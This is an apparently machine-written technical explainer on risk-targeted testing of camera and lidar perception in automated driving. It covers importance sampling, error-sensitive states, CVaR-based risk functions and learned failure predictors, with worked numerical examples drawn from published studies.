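# Targeted adversarial testing of camera and lidar perception in autonomous driving

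## What is tested, and why tests are aimed

An automated driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle without help from a human driver. Most such systems rely on cameras, and many add lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. One part of the software, the perception system, turns the sensor data into a description of the surroundings, usually a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Another part, the planner, uses this list to decide how the car moves. A perception error is any difference between the list and the actual surroundings, such as a missing car, a wrong distance or an obstacle that does not exist. Most perception errors do no harm because new sensor data correct the list a fraction of a second later.

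Targeted adversarial testing is a way to find the errors that cause harm. Testers start by estimating how likely or how severe a failure would be in a given situation, then use that risk estimate to choose which situations to run and which data to alter. "Adversarial" here means that testers deliberately choose hard cases, not necessarily that anyone is attacking the car. These methods are useful because good driving systems fail so rarely that testers learn little by driving around and waiting for a failure.

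### A car brakes ahead

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, tested an automatic braking system in a simulation where a car follows another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind, and the one in front brakes hard. They counted any gap under 2 metres as a crash.

The camera produces a flat image, and the lidar produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. In the standard design, as *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) describes it, one neural network marks the car ahead in the image with a box, a class label and a confidence score, while another fits a three-dimensional box to the lidar points. The system also has to combine the information from the two sensors. In late fusion, it does this after detection by projecting the lidar box into the image and treating the two boxes as one object if they overlap by more than a set threshold.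 In early fusion, it combines the raw data before detection, which requires knowing exactly how the two sensors are positioned relative to each other.

Tracking links the box in the current image to the boxes in earlier ones. The change in position gives the speed, and a tracker can keep following an object through a frame or two in which it isn't detected. Prediction then extends the track to cover what the car ahead may do next, such as stop, keep rolling or turn off. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, count prediction as part of planning. The rest of planning selects a route, a manoeuvre (here, whether to brake) and a trajectory with speeds and steering angles. A control module converts the trajectory into brake and steering commands.

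Each stage relies on the output of the one before, as Khan and colleagues point out, so a detection error can affect braking. Its effect depends heavily on how long it lasts. If a car and the one ahead of it brake equally hard from the same speed, the gap between them shrinks by the distance the follower travels before its brakes come on. At 70 km/h, that is 19.4 metres for each second of delay. At 20 images a second, with no tracker to fill in missed detections, one miss when braking should begin shrinks the gap by about a metre, and sixteen in a row close a 15-metre gap.

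A car can also brake too late when its perception works, so a test that scores only detection can miss the failure. On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus that had pulled out in front of it and slowed down. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the system had perceived both halves of the articulated bus before the rear half hid the front half. The software then kept predicting that the hidden front half would move forward and the rear half would follow, even though the rear half was visibly slowing.

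Not every system has such distinct stages. Some use an end-to-end design, in which one network maps sensor data directly to control commands. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an intermediate design. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into both objects and embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers with no fixed meaning to a human reader, and later components use both. If a tester deletes the braking car from such a system's object list, traces of it may remain in the embeddings.

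### What the sensors measure and how they fail

A camera records reflected light. It captures fine detail, colour and the text on signs, but it doesn't measure distance directly, so the software has to infer distance from geometry. Lidar sends out its own infrared light, so it works in the dark. It also measures distance well, in the common design by timing the echo. A pulse takes about 100 nanoseconds to reach a car 15 metres ahead and return. Distant objects return fewer points, however. Many cars also carry radar, which uses radio waves and works better in fog and rain. Companies disagree about how many of these sensors a car needs. Fortune (2025) contrasted Tesla, which relies on cameras alone, with Waymo, which keeps lidar and radar as an extra margin of safety.

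*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts camera and lidar failures by cause. Environmental causes of camera failures include glare, low sun, raindrops and condensation on the lens, and fog, which reduces contrast. Wear and damage add dead pixels and cracked lenses. Fog, rain and snow scatter lidar pulses, which shortens the range and thins the point cloud. Highly absorptive surfaces return no echo, dirt blocks the lidar's window, and another car's lidar can add false points (crosstalk). Ageing laser diodes lose power, which also shortens the range. Waymo (2026) lists raindrops, road grime and ice as problems for conventional car cameras, and for lidar mentions heavy road spray and distortion of the point cloud near highly reflective signs.

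Some faults come from misalignment between the camera and lidar. In ordinary use, vibration and heat shift the sensors, and the lidar box then lands beside the car in the image instead of on it. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, note that the team behind one large driving dataset had to recalibrate its sensors almost every day.

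### The cost of random testing

The obvious way to measure how often crashes occur is Monte Carlo testing, in which testers draw test cases at random from the assumed distribution, run them and count the failures. If the true failure probability μ is small, N independent runs produce Nμ failures on average, with a standard deviation of about √(Nμ). The relative error of the estimate is therefore roughly 1/√(Nμ), so an error of 1% requires about 10,000 observed failures, however small μ is. For a one-in-a-million event, that means 10 billion runs, the figure that Innes and Ramamoorthy give. Their braking scene lasts five seconds, so 10 billion runs would take about 1,600 years of simulated driving.

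Even checking only whether the failure rate lies below some limit ε takes at least 1/ε runs, according to *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018). In the paper's example, a company decides that one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, so it has to drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that its car is worth deploying. It may need more, because a system that fails at exactly the rate ε has a 37% chance of getting through 1/ε runs without a failure.

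*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimates that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, on real roads to demonstrate their safety. The test fleets of the time would have needed decades or centuries to cover that distance. Waymo has since reached the lower end of the range, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That works out to roughly 185 such crashes, or one in about 1.5 million miles.

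That is enough to compare crash rates with those of human drivers. It is much less useful for finding how perception fails, because the crashes are few and their causes differ. The miles are also driven on public roads, while testing is meant to find faults beforehand. The Cruise collision shows the difficulty at a smaller scale. Cruise's cars had covered more than a million driverless miles with no other collision of that kind. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* attributes the crash to a particular combination of positions, speed and timing, and the company's simulations rarely reproduced it even under very similar conditions.

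### Four ways to aim

Targeted testing concentrates test runs on cases where failure is likely. If testers also want an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, they can use importance sampling, which samples those cases more often than they occur in real driving and weights the results to correct for this.

A tester can aim a test by choosing the scene, which in the example means the starting gap, the speeds of both cars, the weather and the road. Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor, a model that gives the probability of failure from a given starting situation, and used it to choose which situations to run. In their driving experiment, the situation was the shape of a simulated track.

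Within one scene, the tester can choose when an error occurs, which object it affects and what kind of error it is. Missing the car ahead just after it starts to brake shortens the gap by a metre, while the same miss has no effect when both cars are cruising at the same speed. Erasing the car ahead would change the plan, but erasing a parked car on the far side of the street would not. The perception system might lose the car ahead altogether, place it 3 metres too far away or report too high a speed, and the planner may tolerate one of these errors but not another. Disturbances to the sensor data, such as glare in the image or missing lidar points, affect the planner only if they cause an error of this sort in the perception system.

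A method can combine several of these choices. The bus collision required an articulated vehicle, a certain approach and a deceleration within a few seconds of the front half disappearing from view, so a test that varied only one of these conditions would probably have missed it.

### Three activities called "robustness"

Papers on driving perception use "robustness" for work with quite different aims. *RESBev* (2026), for instance, uses the term both for results under fog and snow and for results under deliberately computed attacks on the network.

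Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on driving perception and sorted them into 20 methods, including stickers that mislead a camera-based detector and laser signals that add phantom obstacles to a lidar's point cloud. A malicious person creates these patterns deliberately, so how often they would occur by chance is irrelevant to the attacker. Physical access, equipment and knowledge of the system limit what an attacker can do.

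A corruption benchmark applies a fixed set of degradations to every image or scan in a dataset. Dong and colleagues defined 27 types, from snow to misaligned sensors, at five severities each, and applied them to the validation data of three public driving datasets, though one dataset lacked the information needed for three of the types. Their summary score is the average detection accuracy over all types and severities, weighted equally. This makes detectors easy to compare, and researchers still use the benchmark, as in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026). *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) follows the same plan for driving video, applying 12 camera degradations at five severities to 10 clips. But equal weights don't reflect how often conditions such as snow occur, and a detector can lose accuracy on parked cars and distant traffic without adding any danger.

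Searches for likely natural failures look for what could go wrong without an attacker and how probable it is. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish three tasks, each involving a sequence of disturbances x with probability p(x). Falsification means finding any x that makes the system fail. Most-likely-failure analysis means finding the failing x with the highest p(x), and includes adaptive stress testing, which usually uses reinforcement learning. Failure probability estimation means adding up p(x) over every x that ends in failure. The tasks are not interchangeable, because searches for single failures tend to converge on one and leave the others unexplored, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out.

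### Open and closed loop

In an open-loop test, the system runs on recorded data, and its output does not change what it sees next. Suppose the braking scene was recorded with a human driver who stopped in time. The perception system can miss the car ahead in sixteen consecutive images, but the recording still ends with a safe gap, so the test registers sixteen misses and no crash. Corruption benchmarks are usually open-loop.

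In a closed-loop test, whether in simulation or on a road, the car's actions change what its sensors record next. Sixteen missed detections delay braking, so the car ahead fills more of each new image, and the test can end in a collision. Success is also measured differently, by how well the car drives. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) defines robustness as preserved driving performance when the simulated camera, the lidar or both deliver corrupted data. It scores how much of the route the car completes, with deductions for infractions.

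Closed-loop tests better show how perception errors affect driving, but most run in a simulator with artificial sensor data. Innes and Ramamoorthy warn that rendered camera images differ so much from real ones that a failure in simulation may not correspond to any failure on the road. Recordings contain real camera and lidar data, but they can't show how a perception error would change what happens next.

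### Two assumptions

Every aimed test depends on a noise model and a scene distribution. The noise model is the assumed probability distribution of sensor disturbances or perception errors, and the scene distribution is how often each kind of driving situation occurs. Even a search for any failure at all needs limits on the disturbances and scenes it may try, and those limits are a crude version of both.

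The noise model can change the estimated probability of a crash by many orders of magnitude. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that is right 99% of the time, runs at 20 images a second and has to miss an obstacle for a full second to cause a crash. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.01 to the power of 20, or one in 10^40. But misses caused by glare or fog are not independent, because whatever hides a car in one image will probably hide it in the next. If misses came only in blocks of at least several seconds, a detector with the same accuracy would miss every image in a given second with a probability close to one in 100.

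Corso and colleagues note that testers build the disturbance model from expert knowledge or from data. Both sources have gaps. The model that Innes and Ramamoorthy fitted to a real detector accounts for an obstacle's type, position, rotation and how much of it is hidden, but they acknowledge that it omits weather, time of day and reflections from the road. It also cannot produce phantom obstacles. Dong and colleagues found that detectors performed consistently on their synthetic weather and on real bad weather, but they concede that real disturbances arrive in combinations that no list can cover.

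Scene distributions usually come from recorded driving. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) stresses how few dangerous scenes these recordings contain. It also separates sampling uncertainty, which shrinks as testers add runs, from modelling uncertainty, which does not. Importance sampling helps only with sampling uncertainty. If the assumed scenes include no articulated buses, the Cruise collision has a probability of zero in the test, and reweighting the results cannot change that.

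## Working out where a perception error can cause a crash

Most perception errors do no harm, so a tester who collects errors first and then checks their consequences will discard most of them. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) instead began by working out in which situations a neural network's answer decides whether the car crashes. They then tested the network only on images of those situations.

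### Perfect perception against perception that is always wrong

Testing the whole system at once would mean searching through every image the camera could record, and there are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels. Dreossi and colleagues avoided this search in the first step by replacing the network with two imaginary ones, one that is always right and one that is always wrong. Neither needs an image, so the outcome of a simulated run depends on only a few numbers, such as the car's starting speed and its distance from an obstacle.

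Dreossi and colleagues ran the simulation over the whole range of these numbers, once with each imaginary network. Some starting situations end in a crash even with perfect perception, so a better network would not help. Others end safely even when perception is always wrong. The situations that matter are safe with perfect perception but end in a crash when perception is always wrong. The researchers call these the region of uncertainty, written U⁺ \ U⁻, where U⁺ is the set of starting situations that are safe with perfect perception and U⁻ is the set that are safe even when perception is always wrong.

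Their main example is a simulated emergency braking system. A car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph, starting up to 60 metres away. Radar measures the distance to the stationary vehicle once it is within 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and an image classifier to warn of the vehicle, so the classifier can affect the outcome only in runs that start more than 30 metres away.

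To test the classifier, the researchers generated pictures of a car on a desert road, varying its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. A sample of 1,000 pictures, spread evenly over these three quantities, showed that AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. The researchers then fed some of the pictures in which it had missed the car back into the full simulation. Runs that started at 25 mph and 40 metres, 27 mph and 45 metres, and 31 mph and 56 metres ended in a crash. Three others, including one at 28 mph and 50 metres, ended safely even though the network had missed the car. When the researchers moved the obstacle in the 27 mph run to the side, where AlexNet recognised it, the braking system avoided it. Another network, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away, but this had no effect because radar covers that range.

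The method depends on "always wrong" being the worst case. This is reasonable for a classifier that reports only whether a car is present, since missing one more warning is unlikely to reduce the danger. A full perception system has no single worst behaviour, because a mixture of errors can do more harm than any one of them repeated. The method also classifies each situation only as inside or outside the region, so it doesn't show how much an error raises the risk.

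### Errors as actions

In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) calculate a risk for every combination of situation and error. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of decisions. It consists of states, actions, a cost for each action in each state, and the probability T of moving from one state to another, which depends only on the current state and action. The actions are usually the controller's, but Corso and colleagues keep the controller fixed and make the perception error the action.

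In the example of the car that brakes ahead, the state s contains the gap and the speeds of both cars. Perception adds an error e, so the planner receives s + e instead of s and outputs the command g(s + e). The cars then move to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, g(s + e)). Perception adds another error in that state, and this repeats until the run ends.

The calculation needs a probability π(e | s) for each error e in each state s. A designer can fit π to an existing perception system or base it on expert knowledge. This noise model is much simpler than the perception error models in simulation studies.

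If error e occurs in state s and all later errors follow π, the total cost of the rest of the run, Z(s, e), is still random because the traffic and the later errors are random. Dynamic programming finds the distribution of Z by working backwards from the last step, where the cost follows directly from the state. One step earlier, each combination of state and error can lead to several next states, and the distribution of Z is a mixture of those states' distributions, weighted by how likely each state is. Repeating this back to the start gives a distribution of future cost for every state and error.

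The obvious way to summarise Z is by its average, but the average is only as good as π, which may be a guess made before the perception system exists. Corso and colleagues therefore use conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure common in finance, which averages only the worst outcomes. For a setting α between 0 and 1, it is the average cost over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. With α = 0.9, that means the worst tenth. With α = 0 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 1 only the worst outcome counts. The risk function is

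ρ(s, e) = CVaR_α[Z(s, e)].

### Dangerous states and error-sensitive states

A high ρ can mean that the error is harmful, or just that the car is already in trouble. To separate the two, Corso and colleagues subtract the risk of making no error from the risk of making the worst one:

w(s) = max over e of ρ(s, e) − ρ(s, 0).

Suppose a crash counts as 1, any other outcome counts as 0, and α is 0, so that the risk is the probability of a crash. Three invented situations show the effect of the subtraction.

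| Situation | Crash risk with no error | Crash risk with the worst error | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crash is certain whatever perception reports | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The road is empty | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| The car ahead brakes, and perception may miss it | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

A tester who ranked scenes by crash risk alone would start with the wrong ones. The certain crash is the most dangerous of the three situations, but testing perception there is useless because no perception output can change the outcome. The braking car ahead is fairly safe when perception is correct, but it is the situation where a perception error does the most damage.

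The choice of α can change the ranking. With α = 0.5, only the worse half of outcomes counts. In the braking situation, the risk with no error doubles to 0.10, the risk after a missed car reaches 1, and w rises to 0.90. With α = 0.95, crashes make up all of the worst twentieth of outcomes even when perception is correct, so both risks are 1 and w falls to 0. If α is too high, a crash looks certain in every state with or without an error, and the estimate no longer shows where perception matters.

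### Results for a pendulum and an aircraft

Corso and colleagues used the risk function to train perception systems in two ways. The first adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, to give L + λρ(s, e), where L is the ordinary loss and λ is a chosen weight. Some errors are inevitable, and the extra term makes training favour less harmful ones. The second keeps the ordinary loss but draws more training examples from states with a high w.

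They first tried both on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. A small network estimates the pendulum's angle and speed from camera images, and a run fails when the pendulum tips more than 45 degrees. The direction of an error matters in this task. If the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians, an estimate of 0.4 still produces a push in the right direction, but an estimate of 0, which is off by the same amount, produces no push.

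With 10,000 training examples, the risk-sensitive loss raised the mean time to failure from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500. In a separate experiment with 50 training examples, choosing them by w instead of uniformly raised the mean time to failure from 152 steps to 500. Each figure is an average over five trials, and the baselines were noisy, with standard errors of 62 and 89 steps. The improved figures are the best of five settings of α. All five settings had a higher mean than the baseline, ranging from 391 to 492 steps with the new loss and from 273 to 500 with the chosen examples, but performance dropped when α was too high.

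The aircraft experiment was more realistic. A camera on one aircraft looks for another, and a controller orders a climb or a descent if the camera finds it. The only error in the model is a missed aircraft. Corso and colleagues estimated how often this happens by running an ordinary detector on 10,000 simulated images. The weight w was highest where there was just enough time left to avoid a collision.

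They tested the trained detectors in 1,000 simulated encounters, each of which would end in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft took action. Choosing the training images by w reduced the number of near collisions by 33%. Adding the risk-sensitive loss brought the reduction to 37%, while that loss alone helped only slightly. The gain came from detecting aircraft when a detection could still prevent a near collision, and ordinary accuracy scores barely changed. In a general set of images, the detector found 39% of aircraft, up from 38%, and 79% of its detections were correct, up from 78%.

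Neither experiment is about driving, and the method is hard to transfer to driving, partly because it assumes that perception has no memory, so the current error depends only on the current state. Glare that hides a car for several seconds breaks this assumption, as does a tracker, whose output also depends on earlier images. The value of w for a single missed image can be small even where a full second of misses would be fatal. To capture this, the state would have to include how long the car ahead has gone undetected.

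The method also needs a coarse grid of states. The pendulum example used 41 values for the angle and 41 for the speed. At that resolution, a grid covering a car's own speed and the gaps and speeds of only two other cars would have 41^5, or about 116 million, points. Corso and colleagues suggest replacing the grid with a learned approximation, and a failure predictor trained on past runs is another alternative. Their aircraft model also leaves out false detections because these do not cause collisions there, but on a road, a false detection can make a car brake hard in front of the traffic behind it.

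Later work applied the same idea with different calculations. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, asked how well perception has to perform for the whole system to stay safe. Their method has to run a simulator but doesn't need a model of the simulator's inner workings. However, their example is again an aircraft. Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned perception models using safety scores for the whole system. In simulation, the resulting systems were safer than those with ordinary perception models.

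### Estimating the risk in traffic

Driving has error-sensitive states too. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) compares the effect of the same probability of perception failure in different conditions. At high speed, failures did more harm on open stretches of road than at intersections, while at low speed they did more harm at intersections.

Most driving researchers estimate the effect of an error from the scene at that moment, rather than calculating the distribution of all future costs. The most cautious approach uses reachable sets, which contain every position a road user could reach within a given time. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes several methods that use these sets to mark a zone where detection matters. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023)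 instead counts an object as relevant if minimum rules of behaviour require the car to react to it. Both approaches are meant to work without knowledge of a particular planner.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure how hard the car would have to brake because of an error. For a missed object moving at constant speed, the required deceleration is

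a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t)),

where Δv is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time, which they set to 0.3 seconds. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h would need to brake at 2.0 m/s² from 100 metres away and at 4.3 m/s² from 50 metres. Kaul and colleagues call a miss critical from 4 m/s². For a phantom object, they add up the speed that the car would lose by braking for it.

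They applied these measures to the errors of three detectors on two collections of recorded drives, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the critical thresholds, which fits the idea that most errors are harmless. The remaining errors may not all be dangerous, because the calculation includes any object that could reach the car within five seconds under moderate acceleration, regardless of lanes and road edges. About 90% of the missed cars rated critical on nuScenes were outside the car's path, and their median sideways distance was more than 20 metres.

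A stricter check, which moves both vehicles along a single predicted path, cut the number of critical misses on nuScenes from 2,946 to 47. Most of the original 2,946 involved irrelevant cars, but the stricter check may leave out collisions that a later manoeuvre would make possible. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding candidate failures, not for certifying that a system is safe.

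### Comparing two versions of the scene

Task-aware risk estimation considers where the car plans to go and what other road users will probably do. Antonante, Veer and colleagues designed it to raise an alarm while the car is driving (*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2023). It compares the scene reported by the perception system with an alternative that could be true. For example, if the radar detects an obstacle that the camera misses, the alternative scene contains the obstacle.

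A prediction network generates many possible futures for each scene, given the car's planned path. Each future gets a cost, which might depend on the time left before a collision. Let A be the cost in the reported scene and B the cost in the alternative. The relative scenario risk is

P(B > θ | A ≤ θ),

the probability that the alternative scene is dangerous when the reported one is not. The threshold θ adapts to the scene. It is the cost that a share p of the reported scene's futures do not exceed, so a situation that is risky anyway does not set off the alarm. Like w, the measure isolates the extra risk that comes from the error.

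A and B are related because the two scenes contain nearly the same traffic, but the system can only sample A and B separately. Antonante and colleagues therefore use a copula, a function that links two separate distributions to their joint distribution. However strongly A and B depend on each other, the copula lies between two known limits, which give a lower and an upper bound on the risk. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds a chosen threshold, 0.9 in their experiments.

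The alarm was tested on 100 hand-designed scenarios in the nuPlan driving simulator, with errors such as missing cars, phantom obstacles and wrong speeds. A collision occurred in 24 of them. The best version of the alarm predicted 22 of these collisions, on average 4.7 seconds ahead, and raised five false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines missed collisions and false alarms, was 0.86, compared with 0.43 for the better of two existing methods. The other method, based on reachability, assumed that all road users would steer towards a collision. It predicted 23 of the 24 collisions but also flagged nearly all the harmless scenarios.

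In their experiment, Antonante and colleagues skipped a hard step by building the alternative scenes from the true positions and speeds plus a little random noise. A car on the road would have to infer them from faulty data. This shortcut matters less for a tester, who introduces the error and knows the true scene.

The statistical guarantee also does not cover the best version, which used p = 0.99. The bounds include a margin for sampling error, which is about 0.039 for the experiment's 1,000 samples and 90% confidence. With that margin added, the lower bound requires a cost that 102.9% of the samples do not exceed. No such cost exists, so the published formula gives a lower bound of 0 and the alarm would never go off. The software presumably handles this case differently. The score of 0.86 is therefore an experimental result without the guarantee, which would require about 15,000 samples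 at this setting.

### When better detection makes the decision worse

It seems natural to assume that correcting a perception error can only help. Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, checked this by running the same detector on camera images at low and high resolution. They passed both lists of objects to the same driving software and scored its decisions against the true scene. The decision value of the upgrade is

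V = loss with the low-resolution list − loss with the high-resolution list,

so V is positive when better perception leads to a better decision.

On all 850 nuScenes scenes, upgrading to the high-resolution detector changed the braking loss in only 2,893 of 34,149 frames, and made it worse in 47% of those. Across all the datasets and driving systems tested, that share ranged from 34% to 62%. In one frame, the high-resolution detector found a bus that the other had missed, which exposed a second error. The software misjudged the position of the bus, placed it in the car's path and braked hard for no reason.

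The effect of a perception error can depend on which other errors are present, which is a problem for any method that ranks errors one at a time. The effect can also depend on the planner. In 40 of the 79 frames where the upgrade changed the loss of two driving systems, it helped one and harmed the other. A map of error-sensitive situations may therefore be out of date as soon as the planner changes.

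V also covers only one decision, and a car makes a new one a fraction of a second later. In 70 simulated cases where better perception changed the safety of the next eight seconds, the sign of V matched the direction of the change 57% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 73%, so V may predict the outcome no better than chance. Estimates based on a single moment can help testers choose where to test, but finding out whether the car crashes requires a closed-loop test.

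A car can also use risk rankings to choose its actions. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) trains a network to list the true situations that could have produced a given perception output. The car then acts as if the riskiest of them were real. This requires a ranking in which any command that is safe in a riskier situation is also safe in a less risky one. Braking for a car ahead usually meets this requirement, but hard braking can be dangerous when a lorry is close behind.

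In 45 of 54 simulated cruise-control scenarios, the uncorrected system hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction prevented this in 33 of the 45 and made the trips 2.8% longer on average. In the other 12, the true situation was missing from the network's list at some point. A risk ranking cannot protect against an error that its noise model leaves out. Similarly, w's maximum covers only the errors the designer included.

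## Sampling theory: choosing tests with a learned failure predictor

Calculating a risk for every combination of situation and error becomes impractical once a scene contains more than a few cars. Uesato and colleagues instead train a failure predictor on past runs. Testers can use the predicted probabilities, or scores, to find a failure quickly or to estimate how often failures happen, and the best choice of tests depends on which of these they want to do.

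### Learning from weaker versions

A failure predictor has to be trained on examples of failures, but a good system rarely fails. Uesato and colleagues therefore train the predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the same system, which crash much more often. Developers may already have this data, since a system that learns by trial and error goes through many bad versions before the final one.

To find a failure, testers can generate many candidate situations, score them all with the predictor and simulate the ones with the highest scores. Scoring a situation takes far less time than simulating it. The scores will usually be too high, because the final version of the system fails less often than the earlier versions the predictor learned from, but the search depends only on their order. The method mainly assumes that the final version still fails in the same kinds of situations as the earlier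 ones.

Estimating the failure rate takes more care, because the testers have to correct for how they chose the tests.

### The estimator and the best proposal

Let p(x) be the assumed probability of scene x and f(x) the probability that the system fails in it. Usually f(x) lies somewhere between 0 and 1, because sensor noise and the behaviour of other drivers vary from run to run. The failure rate is

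μ = Σ p(x) f(x),

summed over all scenes. Monte Carlo testing draws scenes from p. Importance sampling draws them from a proposal distribution q and gives each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), so a failure in a scene that comes up ten times too often counts as a tenth of a failure. With C = 1 for a run that fails and C = 0 for one that doesn't, the estimate from N runs is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ C·p(x)/q(x),

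summed over the runs. To see why this works, take a single run. It uses scene x with probability q(x), fails with probability f(x), and then contributes p(x)/q(x). The product of the three is p(x) f(x), and adding this up over all scenes gives μ. The proposal has cancelled out. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any q that gives some probability to every scene in which the system can fail. A bad predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

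The noise depends on q through the variance, which is

(1/N) [Σ p(x)² f(x)/q(x) − μ²].

Only the sum in the brackets can be reduced. Raising q(x) slightly lowers that scene's term at a rate of p(x)² f(x)/q(x)². If this rate were higher for one scene than for another, moving some probability to the first would reduce the total, so at the minimum the rate is the same for all scenes. Taking the square root shows that p(x)√f(x)/q(x) is constant, which means that the best proposal is

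q(x) ∝ p(x)√f(x).

Uesato and colleagues prove this result and use the predictor's score in place of the unknown f. Multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't change q, because q is scaled to sum to 1. For example, if the weaker versions fail exactly ten times as often as the final one in every scene, their failure rates still give the ideal proposal.

Drawing scenes in proportion to p(x) f(x), without the square root, gains nothing over Monte Carlo testing if every scene has some chance of failure, because the sum in the brackets equals μ in both cases. Too few runs go to the safer scenes, so the occasional failure there gets a very large weight. The two proposals are the same when the scene fully determines the outcome, since f is then always 0 or 1 and equals its own square root. In that case, the best proposal gives an estimate with zero variance.

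### An example with two kinds of scene

Suppose common scenes make up 99% of driving and the system fails in 1 of every 10,000, while rare scenes make up 1% and it fails in 1 of every 10. The overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.0011. Rare scenes account for 91% of all failures.

The best proposal samples scenes in proportion to p√f, which is 0.0099 for common scenes and 0.0032 for rare ones, so 24% of the tests should use rare scenes. A failure then gets a weight of 0.041 in a rare scene and 1.3 in a common one. The variance is about 6.5 times lower than with random testing, so testers need about 14,000 runs instead of 91,000 to estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 10% of its value.

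Targeted testing helps much more when the goal is to find a single failure. Random testing takes 910 runs on average to produce one, while testing only rare scenes takes 10, a 91-fold reduction. But testing only rare scenes gives no information about how often the system fails in common ones.

### Savings in simulation

Uesato and colleagues found the same gap in their experiments. Compared with random testing, the predictor reduced the median amount of testing needed to find a failure by a factor of 198 in simulated driving and 3,100 for a simulated humanoid. The reductions for estimating the failure rate were smaller, at factors of 14 and 34.

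The driving experiment varied the track shape in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The driving software received 15 numbers describing its state, with no camera images or lidar points. The results therefore show that a predictor can find roads that are difficult for a controller, but the experiment didn't test whether it can find the glare or missing lidar points that make a perception system fail.

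In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues tested something closer to a full driving system, a neural network that drove on a simulated motorway using rendered images. They varied the behaviour and starting positions of the other cars. They chose tests with the cross-entropy method rather than a predictor trained on weaker versions of the system. The method runs a batch of tests, shifts the proposal towards the most dangerous ones and repeats. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random testing.

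Sensor disturbances are harder to sample than track shapes because they change from one image to the next. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) points out that the earlier work controlled only a small set of fixed parameters. If testers draw a new disturbance for every image, the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its images. A five-second scene at 20 images a second has 100 images. If the proposal makes each disturbance just 10% more likely than the noise model does, the weight of that run is 1/1.1^100, or about 0.00007. Small differences between runs compound in the same way, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

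One remedy is to alter as little as possible. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the behaviour of only one nearby vehicle at a time, and only when a crash is possible. All other vehicles behave as they normally would, so they contribute a factor of 1 to the weight. Another remedy is to let the proposal depend on the current state of the run, as in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. In tests on four simulated systems, this gave more accurate failure-rate estimates than random testing and existing importance-sampling methods.

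### Blind spots

A predictor trained on weaker versions of a system can be wrong about the final one. Developers fix the failures they know about, so the remaining failures may be different, and a fix can introduce new ones. For instance, a predictor trained on Cruise's earlier collisions would have had no example like the collision with the articulated bus.

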